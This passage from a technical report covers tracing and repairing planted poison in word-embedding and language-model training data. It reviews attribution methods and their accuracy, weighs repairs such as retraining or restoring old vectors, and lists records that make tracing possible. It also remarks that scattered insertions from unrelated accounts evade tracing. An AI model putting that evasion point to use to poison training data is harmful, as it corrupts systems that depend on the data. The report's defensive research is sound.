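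Scattered insertions are a more serious problem. Suppose ten documents each add 2 to the count of "aspirin" with each musical word. Removing any one of them lowers the cosine from 0.78 to 0.77, so their separate influences add up to about 0.10, but removing all ten lowers the cosine to zero. A ranking of single documents could therefore place all ten among thousands of harmless ones. It is better to score groups, such as all the text from one account, one website or one week. The formula allows this because the program can subtract many documents' counts together. An attacker who uses unrelated accounts on many websites would still be hard to trace this way.

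### Tracing in language models and sentence encoders

Exact matching works even for very large training sets. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches all 4.6 trillion training tokens of an open language model for word sequences from the model's answer. It takes about 4.5 seconds per answer and usually gives the address of the original web page. The developers warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer.

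Influence methods for language models estimate which training text caused a prediction, but they have to compare gradients with billions of entries. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compressed each gradient to about 65,000 numbers, so their method, TrackStar, could search all 160 billion tokens used to train a model with 8 billion parameters. TrackStar was better than other methods at finding passages that changed the model's prediction. But BM25, a standard search formula that counts matching words and gives rare ones more weight, was better at finding passages that stated the fact being traced. TrackStar leaves out the token embedding layer, so it might miss text whose main effect was to move a token's input vector.

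Greater scale usually means less accuracy. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small model GPT-2 and compared four methods' estimates with the results of 400 retraining runs.

| Method | What it uses | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of training | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few saved stages of training | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.257 |
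| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

MAGIC and SOURCE need saved copies of the model from during training, which outsiders rarely have. All four methods assume that the effect of removing a group of documents is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one, an assumption that fails in the "aspirin" example. Model size is less of an obstacle than it was. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran such methods on a model with 110 billion parameters using four graphics processors, though they scored only 512 short training sequences. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) trained a small encoder to imitate influence rankings, which made scoring 35 times faster.

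Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the test that most resembles tracing a planted neighbour, in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*. They fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 900 ordinary examples and 100 in which one concept replaced another, such as sodium for silver or Korea for Canada. Their method, RepT, compares the model's internal vectors for a wrong answer with those for each training example. Between 88% and 98% of its top 100 results were planted examples, compared with at most 53% for the older methods. But a tenth of the training set was poisoned, a far larger share than an outsider could expect to poison in a large web collection.

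Repetition also makes tracing harder in language models. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts and tried to find the documents that had taught them. When each fact appeared in 50 documents instead of one, the share of those documents found fell from about 90% to below 10% with the TRAK method and from 70% to 45% with EK-FAC. Scoring only each document's most influential tokens, with a different loss function, raised the success of several methods by 35 to 72 percentage points. BM25, a keyword search method, did well throughout because the facts involved distinctive words. It would find a planted product name just as easily, but would have more trouble with a link between two common words.

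A high influence score is a reason to read a document and test the effect of removing it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed all examples of chosen facts or grammatical patterns from the training text to confirm that the models had learned from those examples. The influence methods then ranked relevant text highly on average, but some of that text did not contain the fact or pattern. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) reports that different kinds of influence method also rank a full training set differently. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the actual effect of removing or reweighting examples.

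None of these studies traced a planted link in a sentence encoder. Contrastive training makes this harder because the loss on one pair depends on the other texts in the batch, so a pair has no fixed gradient. An easier approach is to list the training pairs that contain the suspect phrase, tally the texts paired with it, and retrain without the source that supplied the unusual pairings.

### Choosing a repair

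| Repair | Cost | What can stay poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the planted text and retrain | A full training run, then retraining of every system that uses the vectors | Anything the missed passages affect |
| Down-weight the sources | One pass over the documents, with saved counts and context vectors | Much of the link, unless the weight is close to zero |
| Restore the word's old vector | A clean older embedding; loss of the word's recent uses | Other words that the same text moved |
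| Drop the word | The system treats it as unknown | Other words that the same text moved |

Deleting the planted text and retraining is the most thorough repair, but it changes every vector. The new vectors use a different coordinate system, so a classifier trained on the old ones will not work with them. Where possible, it is better to delete only the planted passages than whole documents, because the rest of a document may contain genuine uses of the word that help give it an accurate vector.

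In *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings*, McGovern (2021) proposed a gentler repair, again for bias. It subtracts a fraction of each document's counts in proportion to the document's influence, then updates the affected vectors with the formula from Brunet and colleagues. This avoids full retraining and keeps the old coordinate system. Bias scores fell from 0.577 to 0.461 in one test and from 1.04 to 0.964 in another, while the score on analogies stayed at about 35%. These changes are small, McGovern did not test their significance, and the procedure has to run again for each set of words.

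Partially down-weighting planted text is probably a poor repair. In the "aspirin" example, halving its weight leaves a cosine of 0.70, and even a 95% reduction leaves 0.27. If the team knows which text is planted, it can subtract all of it and use the formula to recalculate the word's vector. This would be a quick fix until the next full training run, though nobody has tested it on planted text.

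An old vector must be rotated into the current coordinate system before it can be restored. A program can learn the rotation from words whose meanings haven't changed, as in word-for-word translation. A new word has no old vector to restore. Dropping the word is the obvious choice if it is an invented string that nobody uses, but dropping the name of a real drug or product would lose the team a useful entry, which might satisfy the attacker.

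None of these repairs fixes systems that have already used the bad vector. A classifier may have adjusted its weights to that vector during training, so replacing it can cause new errors. Synonym lists, translated word lists and stored phrase averages also stay unchanged until someone rebuilds them. The team has to find every such system and either retrain it or test it on sentences that contain the word.

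### Records that make tracing possible

The most important record is a dated copy of the exact text used for training. A list of web addresses isn't enough, because the planted text may have been removed from those pages. The copy should cover every stage of training. For example, the Infini-gram index used in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* leaves out text from the OLMo-2 models' last stage of pretraining, so searching it can't reveal poison planted there.

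Each document also needs a source label with its address or account, date and, for Wikipedia, revision number. A team can use these labels to score documents in groups, which is the best available response to scattered insertions. Labels also help reviewers. Brunet and colleagues could list the 50 most influential New York Times articles by title, and most had an obvious connection to gender and science.

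If the team hashes each document when it arrives and again after filtering, it can later confirm that the stored text is the text it trained on. The hashes also help the team find exact copies of a planted document in its other datasets.

For GloVe, the team should keep a separate count table for each source, along with the context vectors, bias terms and random seeds. It can then leave out a source by subtracting its counts. For word2vec, it should also record the order of the text. Finally, it needs a list of the systems that use each version of the vectors, so that it knows what to repair.

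Storing an index of the training text shouldn't be a problem for word vectors. OLMoTrace keeps its index on 40 terabytes of disks, and at the same rate, an index of the 11.9 billion tokens behind the newest Wikipedia and newswire GloVe vectors would take about 100 gigabytes. Privacy is harder to manage, because a company that trains on résumés or support requests may have to delete them when a customer asks. It could keep the hash, the source label and the date, but could no longer read the passage to judge whether someone had planted it.
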